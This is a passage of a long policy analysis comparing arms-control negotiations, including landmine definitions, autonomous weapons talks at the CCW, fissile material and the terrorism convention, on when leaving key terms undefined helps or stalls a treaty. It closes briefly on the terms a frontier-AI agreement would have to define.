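Deleting "primarily" settled the first case, the one Sommaruga had raised, but not the second. The deletion shows that a secondary purpose counts, but Britain could accept that and still say that a tilt rod is not meant for people at all. The exemption does not settle the second case either, because a device that explodes when a soldier lifts the mine is deliberately aimed at a person, so the exemption is needed under both readings.

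The drafting history supports the ICRC's position. Supporters of "intentionally" repeatedly explained that the word was meant to ensure the ban covered mines that explode from an innocent act, and Britain accepted it after hearing this. The Vienna Convention allows readers to consult such history when the text is ambiguous, as "designed" seems to be. The ICRC's argument is also convincing for tilt rods, because an engineer who chooses a fuse that light contact will trigger can foresee that people will trigger it.

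Britain's objection is stronger for mines that only a freak accident would set off. The ICRC's own wording became narrower over time. *Statement made by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2002) described the ban as covering fuses "capable of" being detonated by a person. By September 2003 the ICRC was describing mines that a person could "easily" detonate, and in 2019 it referred to a mine's "normal functioning".

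A technical threshold could separate the easy cases from the rare ones. Canada held that a pressure fuse on an anti-vehicle mine should not react to less than 150 kilograms, which is more than most people weigh. Zambia put the same figure in its 2003 law. The treaty contains no such number, and a threshold does not help with tilt rods or tripwires, which react to a light touch. It may also fail in the field. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* mentions reports that deminers found anti-vehicle mines without their pressure plates, which made the mines far more sensitive.

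Most governments never took a public position. In June 2005 Landmine Monitor (2005) found that only 27 of the treaty's 144 parties had expressed a view or described their practice. Germany was then one of five that thought the treaty did not apply to anti-vehicle mines at all, but it changed sides that November. A year later Landmine Monitor (2006) listed 24 governments that supported the functional reading and four (Britain, Denmark, France and Japan) that rejected it. The parties had still not reached agreement by 2019, when the ICRC described differing views on whether "designed" refers to intention or function.

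States differed less in practice than in their legal positions. Britain had told CCW members that it considered tilt rods, tripwires and break wires unacceptable ways of detonating anti-tank mines. Slovakia adapted or removed mines with sensitive fuses, and Albania planned to destroy its own. These steps reduced the danger but did not settle the definition, and a government that takes them as policy can reverse them.

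### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five countries have left the treaty since December 2025, the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left first, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

The treaty's definitions do not seem to have contributed to these withdrawals. When the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal in March 2025, they said that security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated", as ABC News' *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty* reported. Finland's defence minister cited Russia's use of massed infantry in Ukraine. All five governments wanted mines to use against soldiers on foot, which the treaty bans under any reading, so a narrower definition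 that left out sensitive anti-vehicle mines would not have satisfied them. Lithuania planned to start producing anti-personnel mines in 2026, according to Brussels Signal (2025). Estonia had told Landmine Monitor in 2006 that armies should not use mines with tripwires, break wires or tilt rods.

Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The negotiators argued at length over withdrawal. The first Austrian draft allowed it at 90 days' notice if extraordinary events threatened a country's supreme interests, while some governments wanted no right to withdraw at all. The final text requires six months' notice, and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing country is engaged in an armed conflict. Ukraine therefore could not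 leave during the war, unlike the five countries that left while at peace.

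## Why has defining autonomous weapons taken more than a decade?

CCW members have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2013 but still have no operative definition of them. In September 2026 they agreed on a non-binding working characterization, which some news reports treated as a definition. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), for example, reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text defining these weapons.

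A group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2017. From 2024 to 2026, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, its task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Governments could therefore draft possible rules without promising to turn them into a treaty.

### Does a definition have to come first?

Palayer and Bruun (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that Russia and Türkiye held that governments must agree on a definition before they discuss any rules. Most other states thought a working characterization was enough to determine what the rules should contain.

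The best argument for the Russian and Turkish position is that a government cannot judge how a rule will affect it until it knows which weapons the rule covers. A navy might accept a rule requiring a person to approve every attack by future robots, but not by the guns that defend its ships against missiles, because those guns may have to fire faster than a person can react. Provisional wording can also become permanent, as Britain's 1969 phrase about peaceful justification did in the biological weapons treaty. Even the ICRC, which supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the characterization of these weapons "the foundation for all subsequent provisions" in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

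The best argument on the other side is that the right definition depends on the rule. A broad definition may suit a duty to test weapons, while a ban needs a narrower one. Support had also grown for a two-tier structure that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Under that structure, a weapon that fits the definition is not automatically illegal, so governments can discuss the rules before they settle every borderline case. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automated transcript of the group's last session, Ireland calls it "futile" to seek a watertight characterization before negotiations and doubts that one exists.

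Ireland's position is the more practical way to begin. The chemical weapons negotiators also argued about borderline cases until the last weeks, when they already knew what most of the treaty would require. But starting this way only postpones the question Russia and Turkey raised, because a binding treaty would still need an operative definition.

### Three disputes in 2024

In 2024 most states supported describing autonomous weapons as systems that, "once activated, can select and engage a target" without further human intervention. Many states had used this description for years. Palayer and Bruun cite, for example, draft articles from 2023 by the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea. Three disputes still kept the group from agreeing on it.

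The first disagreement was over what counts as human intervention. A person always does something before a weapon attacks, even if only choosing an area and a type of target. Hardly any weapon is autonomous if that counts, but if only the final decision to fire counts, the term may cover missiles that armies have used for decades.

States also disagreed about which weapon systems to include. "Fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch, were still a difficult case in 2026, when some delegations worried that excluding them would make the characterization too narrow.

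The third dispute was over the word "lethal". A majority of states wanted to drop it, and many argued that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and its effects, not on how the weapon works. An autonomous weapon can injure people or destroy a radar station without killing anyone. But the word was in the group's mandate, and some delegations, including South Korea, wanted to keep it.

### How the wording changed

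At the group's second session in 2024, In den Bosch introduced a rolling text. The table traces the characterization from that year to the group's last day.

| Date | How the text described the weapons | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Systems that can "select and engage a target" once activated | Most states supported this, but the group did not agree on it |
| September 2025 | An "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "select and engage a target" | The description now named the parts of the system |
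| December 2025 | A "functionally integrated combination" that can "identify, select, and engage a target" | The list of functions now included "identify", and new wording dealt with people who set target parameters |
| 4 September 2026 | A system that "is capable of" these functions | An exclusion now covered attacks on targets that people had already chosen |

The word "identify" was one of the most debated issues in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. Including it could narrow the characterization, because a government could argue that a weapon does not perform all three functions if a person identifies the possible targets and the machine only chooses among them. The chair put the word back for the next version and added a subparagraph, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Under that subparagraph in the GGE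 on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a system still fits the characterization if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets.

The group kept the word "lethal" but removed most of its effect. Under another subparagraph, using a system only to injure people or damage objects does not exclude it from the characterization. In the final session, South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence. New Zealand replied that this could make the characterization too narrow and contradict the subparagraph.

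The exclusion was harder to settle. It was meant for cases where people had already chosen a specific target or group of targets. Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan thought it left a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates. Delegations also argued about word order. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets", because the first phrase makes clear that a person has chosen each target in the group.

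On the last day, In den Bosch read out his understanding of the paragraph, according to an automated United Nations transcript. He said that a specific group meant one that the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined themselves, such as a particular formation. Under this reading, a system was still covered if those people had chosen only a class of targets and left the system to pick from it.

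Some invented cases show where this puts the boundary:

- A pilot watches a video feed from an armed drone and fires at a tank. The drone is outside the characterization, because a person selects and engages the target.
- An army sends a drone to circle over a valley for six hours and attack anything shaped like a tank. The drone is inside, although people chose both the valley and the shape.
- An officer picks out a column of five tanks and launches a missile that homes in on them. The missile is outside, because the officer chose that particular column.
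- The same missile takes three hours to find the column, and by then civilian cars have joined it. This is the kind of case that worried Ireland and Brazil. An exclusion with no limit on time would still leave the missile outside.

In den Bosch also said that the characterization depended on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. Recording an answer this early was sensible, given the long dispute over "designed" in the landmine treaty. Nobody challenged his reading when he invited comments, but it is not an agreed statement.

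### The mandate of November 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus that night. By then 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In November the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Jurist names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leaders of this effort at the review conference.

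Decisions required consensus, so a majority was not enough. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons and also raised procedural objections. A philanthropic group that AFP quoted in September also listed India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

The compromise mandate gives the group of experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. CCW members will decide whether it is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only when the drafting is finished. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the talks should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows but states could regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

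The definition also remains open. The December 2025 text allowed for later changes to the characterization and for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". Türkiye relied on the equivalent paragraph in September when it said the wording was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings. Whether to ban autonomous weapons that target people is also unresolved. The ICRC wants such a ban, but the group's draft report did not contain one.

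### A hard concept or a way to block rules?

Autonomous weapons are hard to define. Inspectors can weigh a missile, but a weapon's autonomy depends on how the machine and its users divide a task, so it can change from one mission to the next. Even governments that wanted a treaty disagreed with one another about the wording, which suggests that the dispute was not just a delaying tactic.

The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons does not explain very well why it took thirteen years. Once the group had a shared draft, it agreed on a characterization in about two years. It held only 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026, although earlier discussions and many informal consultations must have helped.

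The other explanation is that some governments used the missing definition to delay rules they did not want. Palayer and Bruun name two states that demanded a definition first, Türkiye and Russia, and both also opposed binding rules. On the last day of the September session, Türkiye said that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or a basis for one. A few days later, Russia welcomed the group's report but said it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, according to the automated transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

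The lack of a definition does not seem to have been the main obstacle to a treaty, since there is little sign that the agreement in September weakened opposition. The United States had also signed on to a similar characterization in 2023 and still resisted binding rules in 2026.

Opponents also had ways to slow the talks that did not require a dispute over the definition. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure for a CCW meeting unless other states restricted observers' participation. Varella writes for a group that campaigns for a ban, but the tactic fits what happened in the negotiating group's final week. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts to widely supported provisions, including references to the design and development of these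 weapons and to whether they are predictable and explainable. Austria complained of important deletions and of "partly fundamental changes" that a few delegations had demanded at the last minute.

Russia could fairly reply to part of this argument that it had asked for a definition, and that a characterization anyone may revisit is not one. Russia and Türkiye could each have vetoed the characterization in September, but neither did, which suggests they cared more about what the wording would commit them to than about the wording itself. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, France and Portugal used the same fact to persuade others to compromise, reminding delegates that they were not negotiating a treaty.

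The concept is difficult, which probably explains much of the time spent on drafting. Opposition to binding rules probably explains most of the remaining delay. Demanding a definition suited opponents because the request was reasonable and they could repeat it every year under the consensus rule. But motives are hard to prove, and a government can sincerely want to know what a treaty would cover while hoping there won't be one.

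### Leaving the CCW

Some supporters of a treaty want to take the issue out of the CCW, as governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Like-minded states could then adopt a text by vote and restore the provisions that Russia and the United States had removed. They could hold their own conference or use the UN General Assembly, which adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The Assembly also includes states outside the CCW, and Palayer and Bruun note that its discussions can cover human rights, ethics and the spread of these weapons as well as the laws of war. But voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than joining a treaty does, so the 164 states that voted in favor would not necessarily join one.

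The main objection to negotiating outside the CCW is that the countries most likely to build and use these weapons would stay out. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive. Britain has not opposed the talks in the same way, but it describes the CCW as "uniquely suited" to the subject. The objection is more serious than it was for landmines, which are old and fairly simple weapons, because a state that limits its autonomous weapons may fear falling behind in a technology that its rivals are still developing. Bangladesh, which wants negotiations to start soon, told the group that states restrict weapons when doing so "serves their security better than retaining them". The five countries that recently left the landmine treaty had decided that giving up mines no longer served their security better than keeping them.

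Still, the objection depends on talks in the CCW eventually binding the main military powers, which the November mandate does not guarantee. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* had predicted that Russia, the United States or others might veto negotiations or insist on a non-binding instrument. If the talks end in 2028 with a voluntary framework, the main powers will have taken part without accepting any new legal limits. A treaty negotiated elsewhere would not bind them either, but it would bind its own members, who would have to agree on an operative definition.

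## When does leaving a term open help a negotiation, and when does it stop one?

Nearly all the talks described so far began with an important term undefined, and several still produced a treaty. The table compares them with talks on cluster munitions, terrorism and fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium at the core of nuclear weapons). Governments finished the cluster munitions treaty in 2008 but have not finished the other two.

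| Talks | Agreed before formal talks | Open at the start | How the parties settled it | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969–71 | Nothing jointly, but Britain had drafted the test of peaceful justification | Toxins, and whether to include chemical weapons | Britain accepted toxins in 1970, and the Soviet bloc let chemical weapons wait in 1971 | Agents, quantities, "hostile purposes" |
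| Chemical weapons, 1984–92 | The purpose criterion, in US–Soviet talks by 1979 | Tear gas, binary weapons, the role of toxicity | Compromises in the last weeks, in June 1992 | "Law enforcement", "method of warfare" |
| US–Soviet missiles, 1969–79 | Little beyond a wish for limits | "Strategic", "heavy", "new" | Ranges, weights and lists in SALT II | "Strategic" as a general term |
| Landmines, 1996–97 | A definition from the CCW's 1996 protocol | "Primarily", and anti-handling devices | Austria's draft of March 1997, with small changes at Oslo | Whether "designed" refers to intention or function |
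| Cluster munitions, 2007–08 | A ban on those that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians" | Which ones those were | Five technical conditions, in May 2008 | How reliable a self-destruct device must be |
| Biological protocol, 1995–2001 | The words of the 1972 treaty | Whether to define them further | They did not | Every disputed term |
| Autonomous weapons, since 2013 | Only the subject | Human intervention, "lethal", which systems to include | A non-binding characterization, in September 2026 | An operative definition |
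| Fissile material, since 1994 | A ban on production for weapons | Existing stocks | They have not | The treaty's scope |
| Terrorism, since 1996 | Treaties on particular acts, such as taking hostages | Armies and armed groups | They have not | Whom the treaty leaves out |

In the talks that produced treaties, governments largely agreed about the typical cases in a category and argued mostly about whether it included borderline ones, such as snake venom, tear gas or a mine that a truck could also set off. The missile talks were the exception, because the two sides disagreed about whole classes of weapon, and those talks took ten years.

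The cluster munition talks are the best example of an open term helping. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 governments promised to ban the harmful types by the end of 2008, without specifying which types were harmful. Britain could therefore join while hoping to keep part of its stock. Later drafts defined cluster munitions broadly and left a blank for exclusions, so a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to show that it was safe enough. Governments had earlier discussed cluster munitions in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where critics had to show that a weapon was too dangerous.

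The final treaty exempts a munition from its ban only if it has fewer than ten bomblets, and each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms both to self-destruct and to deactivate itself. A weapon must meet all of these criteria, which drafters call cumulative. A shell with two heavy, sensor-guided bomblets that self-destruct but cannot deactivate themselves is still illegal. Britain gave up its last types of cluster munition during the final conference in Dublin.

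### What theories of negotiation predict

In *The Practical Negotiator* (1982), I. William Zartman and Maureen Berman divide negotiation into three phases. The parties work out whether a deal is possible, agree on a formula, and then settle the details. A formula is a shared understanding of the problem and of the terms on which the parties will trade. It can leave the words it uses undefined. At Vladivostok in 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on equal ceilings, then spent more than four years deciding what counted towards them.

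On this theory, negotiators can safely leave a term open if it is a detail, but not if it is part of the formula. But a formula is much easier to recognise afterwards. In 1995, for example, a ban on producing fissile material looked like one.

James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) explains that some terms are so hard to settle because governments have more reason to hold out for favourable wording when they expect a treaty to last. Suppose a government would gain an amount *g* each year from its preferred definition, and values each year's gain at a fraction δ of the gain a year earlier. Under a permanent treaty, the definition is worth *g* + *g*δ + *g*δ² + …, or *g*/(1 − δ). That equals two years' gains if δ is 0.5 and ten if δ is 0.9, so a patient government can rationally accept a much longer delay. The same patience makes a finished treaty easier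 to enforce, because a government that values future cooperation has more to lose by cheating.

Negotiators finished the biological weapons treaty in a little over two years, even though the ban was permanent. President Nixon had renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, so the United States had little to gain from narrow wording. The quick agreement is consistent with Fearon's argument, under which parties bargain hard only where the wording matters to them.

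In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Barbara Koremenos argues that states unsure how a treaty's benefits will be divided can instead limit its duration and renegotiate once they know more. One of her examples is the NPT, whose parties agreed to an initial term of 25 years and extended it indefinitely in 1995. The Chemical Weapons Convention's simplified procedure for changing its schedules of chemicals also lets parties adjust the treaty as they learn.

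This kind of flexibility is different from vagueness, though the two are easily confused. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention name exact substances, and the treaty sets out how to change the list. The same treaty leaves "law enforcement" vague and has no special procedure for clarifying it.

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording that each side can accept because each reads it differently. Itay Fischhendler's *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (2008) examines the harm it can do, using the water provisions of the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. The treaty was easier to sign because it did not specify how the two countries would share a shortage. When a severe drought came in 1999, Israel proposed cutting its water deliveries to Jordan, and the two governments had to negotiate the missing rule during the crisis.

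The ABM Treaty's wording on "other physical principles" caused little trouble for thirteen years, until the United States had a laser programme that depended on one reading. An ambiguity in a finished treaty may do no harm until someone has to act on it, but negotiators must deal with an ambiguity in their mandate as soon as they start drafting.

### The Shannon mandate

In 1994 the Conference on Disarmament asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find terms on which it could negotiate a fissile material treaty. States disagreed mainly over whether the treaty should cover material they had already made. Suppose one state has ten tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium and its rival has two. A ban on production alone would make the eight-tonne gap permanent. A treaty that also covered stocks might require the first state to declare its material or give some of it up.

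Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt held out for a mandate that explicitly included existing stocks of fissile material, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). The five recognised nuclear-weapon states and India replied that the UN resolution behind the talks, which every government had accepted, covered only future production. The treaty's name was also disputed. According to NTI's *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, states that want to include stocks tend to leave out the word "cut-off", which suggests a treaty about future production (UNIDIR, 2023).

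Some delegations thought the mandate covered only future production of fissile material, some thought it included past production, and others also wanted to discuss managing the material. In March 1995, *The Shannon Mandate* (Shannon, 1995) reported the solution, which was to negotiate a ban on "the production of fissile material" with the understanding that the mandate "does not preclude any delegation from raising" any of these issues.

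Pakistan and its allies could therefore raise the question of stocks, but nobody had promised them an answer. The nuclear-weapon states kept a title that referred only to production. Shannon was pleased that delegations "with strong views were able to join consensus", and he expected negotiations to begin.

The Conference did not set up a negotiating committee until August 1998. It based the decision, which the Acronym Institute reprints, on Shannon's mandate. The committee met for only a few weeks, and the Conference did not renew it the next year.

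The open question about stocks was not the only thing that held up the negotiations. UNIDIR's *Fissile Material Negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament* (2023) also covers disputes over the Conference's programme of work and attempts to link fissile material to other subjects. In 2004 the Bush administration decided that nobody could realistically verify a fissile material treaty, because effective inspections could harm key members' security and would cost more than many countries wanted to pay. The Acronym Institute saw this as essentially a rejection of Shannon's mandate, which called for an effectively verifiable treaty. President Obama reversed the American position in 2009, and that May the Conference adopted a programme of work that included negotiations. Pakistan then blocked the negotiations from starting.

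Pakistan's stated reason is the one it gave in 1995. In a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, it called a treaty that left out existing stocks a "non-starter" that would "perpetuate asymmetries". It added that the treaty's main advocates were states for which a ban would be "cost-free", and that the Shannon mandate had "outlived its utility". Pakistan has an interest in this argument, since it is still producing material and has a larger rival in India. But its claim about the advocates is largely correct, because the United States, Russia, Britain and France had all announced long before that they had stopped producing fissile material for weapons. Cuba raised a similar objection in 2025, when it abstained on a resolution about the treaty because it considered a ban on production alone insufficient, according to an automated United Nations transcript.

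The talks were no closer to starting in 2026. In June, Pandey (2026) described the proposed treaty as deadlocked for over three decades. *The NPT after New York* (Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, 2026) reports that successive drafts at that year's NPT review conference weakened or removed a reference to a moratorium on production, along with several other commitments.

In August, Pakistan took over the rotating presidency of the Conference on Disarmament. Its representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, compared the Conference to a bus whose passengers cannot agree on a destination, and said that the bus was not to blame. APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) reports his argument that the same body had negotiated major treaties under essentially the same rules. Pakistan has an interest in defending those rules because it has used them to block talks, but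 the comparison fairly describes the fissile material dispute, in which some governments want to stop arsenals from growing and others want to reduce the largest ones.

The ambiguity in the Shannon mandate did little harm in 1995, because a mandate that settled whether the treaty would cover existing stocks would probably not have won consensus. But the ambiguity postponed the dispute without making it easier to resolve.

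### The terrorism convention

India proposed a comprehensive convention on terrorism in 1996, and a UN committee set up that December later took on the drafting. The convention would require its members to prosecute or extradite suspects. States had already agreed on treaties against particular acts, including hijacking and taking hostages, without a general definition of terrorism.

The committee has drafted nearly the whole treaty. The text before the General Assembly's working group in 2024 contained a preamble and "articles 1, 2, and 4 to 27" (Pieris, 2024, *Oral report of the Chair of the Working Group*). Article 3, the exclusion clause, is missing. Article 2 already outlines the offence as causing death, serious injury or serious damage in order to intimidate a population or compel a government to act. The dispute is over whose violence falls outside that description.

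One proposal would exclude the activities of "armed forces" during an armed conflict, because the laws of war already govern them. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 states, proposed excluding the activities of "the parties" to a conflict and adding situations of foreign occupation. Some invented cases show what depends on the choice:

- An army shells a town during a war. Both versions leave this to the laws of war.
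- An armed group attacks a patrol of soldiers who are occupying its territory. The second version excludes the attack. Under the first, the answer depends on whether the group counts as an armed force.
- The same group bombs a bus full of civilians. The laws of war forbid this, but under the second version the group could argue that the convention does not apply.

In the General Assembly's legal committee in 2024, Yemen and Jordan stressed the difference between terrorism and a right to struggle against occupation, according to the United Nations. India rejects any exception for such struggles. *India calls for early adoption of international pact against terrorism* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, reports an Indian delegate's argument that nothing justifies targeting civilians and that nobody can separate "good" terrorism from "bad". The article presents the dispute from India's side.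 A government could accept the delegate's point about civilians and still want the definition of terrorism to exclude attacks on occupying soldiers.

Governments have had possible wording to choose from. Pieris, the Sri Lankan diplomat who chaired the working group, offered his own definition in 2024. It drew on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty that treats certain struggles against colonial rule and foreign occupation as international armed conflicts. Ben Saul, the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, has also published a model definition. According to GICJ's *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights*, it protects impartial humanitarian work, protests that do not cause death, and wartime conduct that complies with the laws of war.

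The working group met only twice in 2025, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*. In July 2026 the General Assembly voted 140 to 3 for a counter-terrorism text that urges states to "make every effort" to adopt the convention, Prokerala's *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India* reported. The legal committee debated the subject again in early October, with another recommendation to set up a working group "with a view to finalizing" the draft, according to the UN Sixth Committee.

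Most of the treaty is ready, which may make the last article harder to agree on, because governments have already settled nearly everything they could have offered each other in exchange.

### Testing seven conditions

People offer various conditions to explain why negotiators could settle an open term in one case and not in another. The next table sorts the five completed negotiations and the four stalled ones by whether they met each condition. Some placements are judgement calls. "Missiles" refers to SALT II. A negotiation counts as having a deadline even if the parties missed it.

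| Condition | Concluded with it | Concluded without it | Stalled despite it | Stalled without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared aim | All five | None | None | All four |
| Known items that physical features can sort | Missiles, landmines, cluster munitions | Biological, chemical | Fissile material | Biological protocol, autonomous weapons, terrorism |
| Many documented casualties | Chemical, landmines, cluster munitions | Biological, missiles | Terrorism | Biological protocol, autonomous weapons, fissile material |
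| A deadline | Chemical, missiles, landmines, cluster munitions | Biological | Biological protocol, autonomous weapons | Fissile material, terrorism |
| A possible vote | Landmines, cluster munitions | Biological, chemical, missiles | Terrorism | Biological protocol, autonomous weapons, fissile material |
| A chair or sponsor in control of the draft | Biological, chemical, landmines, cluster munitions | Missiles | Biological protocol, autonomous weapons, terrorism | Fissile material |
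| No holdout able to block | All five | None | None | All four |

Terms are easier to draft when the items they cover are known. The cluster munition negotiators, for example, could count and weigh bomblets. But no physical feature separates a vaccine laboratory's anthrax from a weapon maker's, and governments still agreed to ban biological weapons by defining the ban in terms of purpose. Chemists can identify plutonium very precisely, but this has not helped the fissile material talks.

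Evidence of harm did much to strengthen the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Bennett argues that talks need a sense of urgency to begin, whether from horrific use of a weapon or from an imminent threat. That may be right about how talks begin, but terrorism has killed a great many people without bringing governments closer to agreeing on how to define it.

**Deadlines** seem to help governments that already want a deal. The chemical weapons negotiators had instructions to aim to finish in 1992, and they settled several definitions in the last weeks. The SALT II negotiators were under pressure to finish before the 1972 Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, but they took almost two years longer. Negotiations on the biological weapons protocol were meant to finish by the November 2001 review conference, but they collapsed four months before it.

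If a text can be adopted by vote, one government cannot block it. This made the strict landmine definition possible at Oslo, but three of the five successes came without a vote. The General Assembly could in principle adopt the draft terrorism convention by vote. It has not done so, probably because an extradition treaty would be much less useful if the states that object to its definition did not join.

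**Control of the draft** has a more limited effect. Bennett's interviews suggest that an incompetent or partisan chair usually makes progress impossible. A good chair can break a deadlock over wording, as Austria did when it deleted "primarily" between meetings. But Tibor Tóth's control of the biological protocol's text did not give governments a reason to accept it.

Only the shared aim and the absence of a holdout sort all nine cases correctly, and both results are suspect. A government looks like a determined holdout in hindsight because the talks failed. In February 1971, an observer could easily have called the Soviet bloc a determined holdout because it was still demanding one treaty for both chemical and biological weapons, but it gave way the next month.

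A **shared aim** is somewhat easier to check for without knowing the outcome, and an observer could have done so early on in three cases. In 1979, well before the final chemical weapons text, the superpowers declared that they wanted a comprehensive ban. In 1995 Shannon recorded three incompatible views of what a fissile material treaty should cover. Some CCW members have opposed any new binding rules on autonomous weapons.

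The best-supported answer is that leaving a term open helps when governments agree on what the treaty should achieve but disagree about which items it must cover, because they can then trade over borderline cases. If the open term decides what the treaty is for, leaving it open only postpones the main dispute. Nine cases can't prove this, and the military value of the weapons may explain some of the pattern. Bennett includes weapons that have lost much of their military value among the areas where arms control has succeeded, a description that fits biological weapons in 1971 but not fissile material in South Asia.

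### The case for defining terms first

Russia and Türkiye insisted on defining autonomous weapons before discussing rules, and both opposed binding rules. The general argument for defining terms first does not depend on their motives.

Ambiguous wording can make positions harder to change. A government that joins talks under such wording will usually rely on its own reading, and it tells its parliament and armed forces what it has secured. Any later compromise then looks like giving up something it already had. The fissile material dispute, in which both sides could cite the 1995 mandate, fits this pattern.

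Ambiguity also favours whoever acts first after signature. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-19 while "heavy" missile had no agreed meaning, and the United States could only complain. Inspectors cannot check a limit that the parties interpret differently. Governments that distrust each other therefore have good reason to agree on definitions while they can still refuse to sign.

The successful treaties further support this view. The chemical weapons negotiators, for example, started with a core definition that the superpowers had already worked out. Bennett argues that political opportunities for arms control are brief and that the technical and legal work has to be ready when one comes. Experts who start on definitions only when ministers want a treaty may be too late.

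States can prepare definitions early without making agreement on them a condition for negotiating. In the 2025 debate on terrorism, some delegations thought it was too early to start negotiating at a treaty conference while states disagreed about key concepts. The working group had been trying to resolve that disagreement for many years. When states must agree on a definition before negotiating the rest of a treaty, they also have less to offer each other in exchange for concessions. In the chemical weapons talks, states prepared definitions early but negotiated while terms were still open, and they produced the most detailed definitions of the five.

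### The talks that left no treaty

Researchers study abandoned talks less often than concluded treaties because abandoned talks leave much less evidence. A concluded treaty leaves an official text, commentaries and diplomats who are proud of their work. Bennett's ten treaties, for example, were chosen partly for their success. Even if all ten had started with open terms, this would not show that open terms help, since ten failed negotiations might have started the same way.

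The nine cases here have a similar problem because all of them began with something undefined. Comparing them can suggest which kinds of open term are dangerous, but it cannot show whether leaving terms open generally makes success more likely. The cases also leave out talks that never began because nobody could describe their subject.

Earlier negotiations failed in a similar way. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments accepted the idea of limiting the most offensive weapons first, but their experts could not agree which weapons those were, partly because each country tended to regard its own as defensive. Everybody knew what a battleship or a tank was, but the meaning of "offensive" decided who would have to disarm, much as the meaning of "stocks" does in the fissile material dispute.

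A further objection is that the landmine and cluster munition treaties got broad definitions easily because the major military powers stayed away. There is much truth in this. The United States, Russia, China and India did not take part in the Dublin negotiations on cluster munitions. They would probably have demanded more exclusions, and under consensus rules they could have blocked a treaty without them.

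But "easily" is an exaggeration, because several governments in Dublin owned cluster munitions, and Britain gave up weapons it had gone there to protect. At Oslo in 1997, the United States argued for its mixed mine systems until the last working day. The objection also fails for biological and chemical weapons, where the superpowers themselves agreed to broad definitions. Those definitions let them keep vaccines, industrial chemicals and police tear gas, so they gave up less by accepting a broad definition than the owners of mines would have.

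Whether an agreement can work without the main powers depends on what it is meant to change. A landmine treaty helps farmers in every country that joins, even if the United States does not. A production ban agreed without India and Pakistan would mostly bind countries that had already stopped producing or had never started.

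## Which terms would an agreement on frontier AI have to settle?

Governments negotiating limits on frontier AI would have to decide which systems count as frontier AI and which training runs the limits cover. They would also have to agree on how to define superintelligence, dangerous capabilities and loss of control. They would have many existing definitions to choose from. LawAI's literature review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI.

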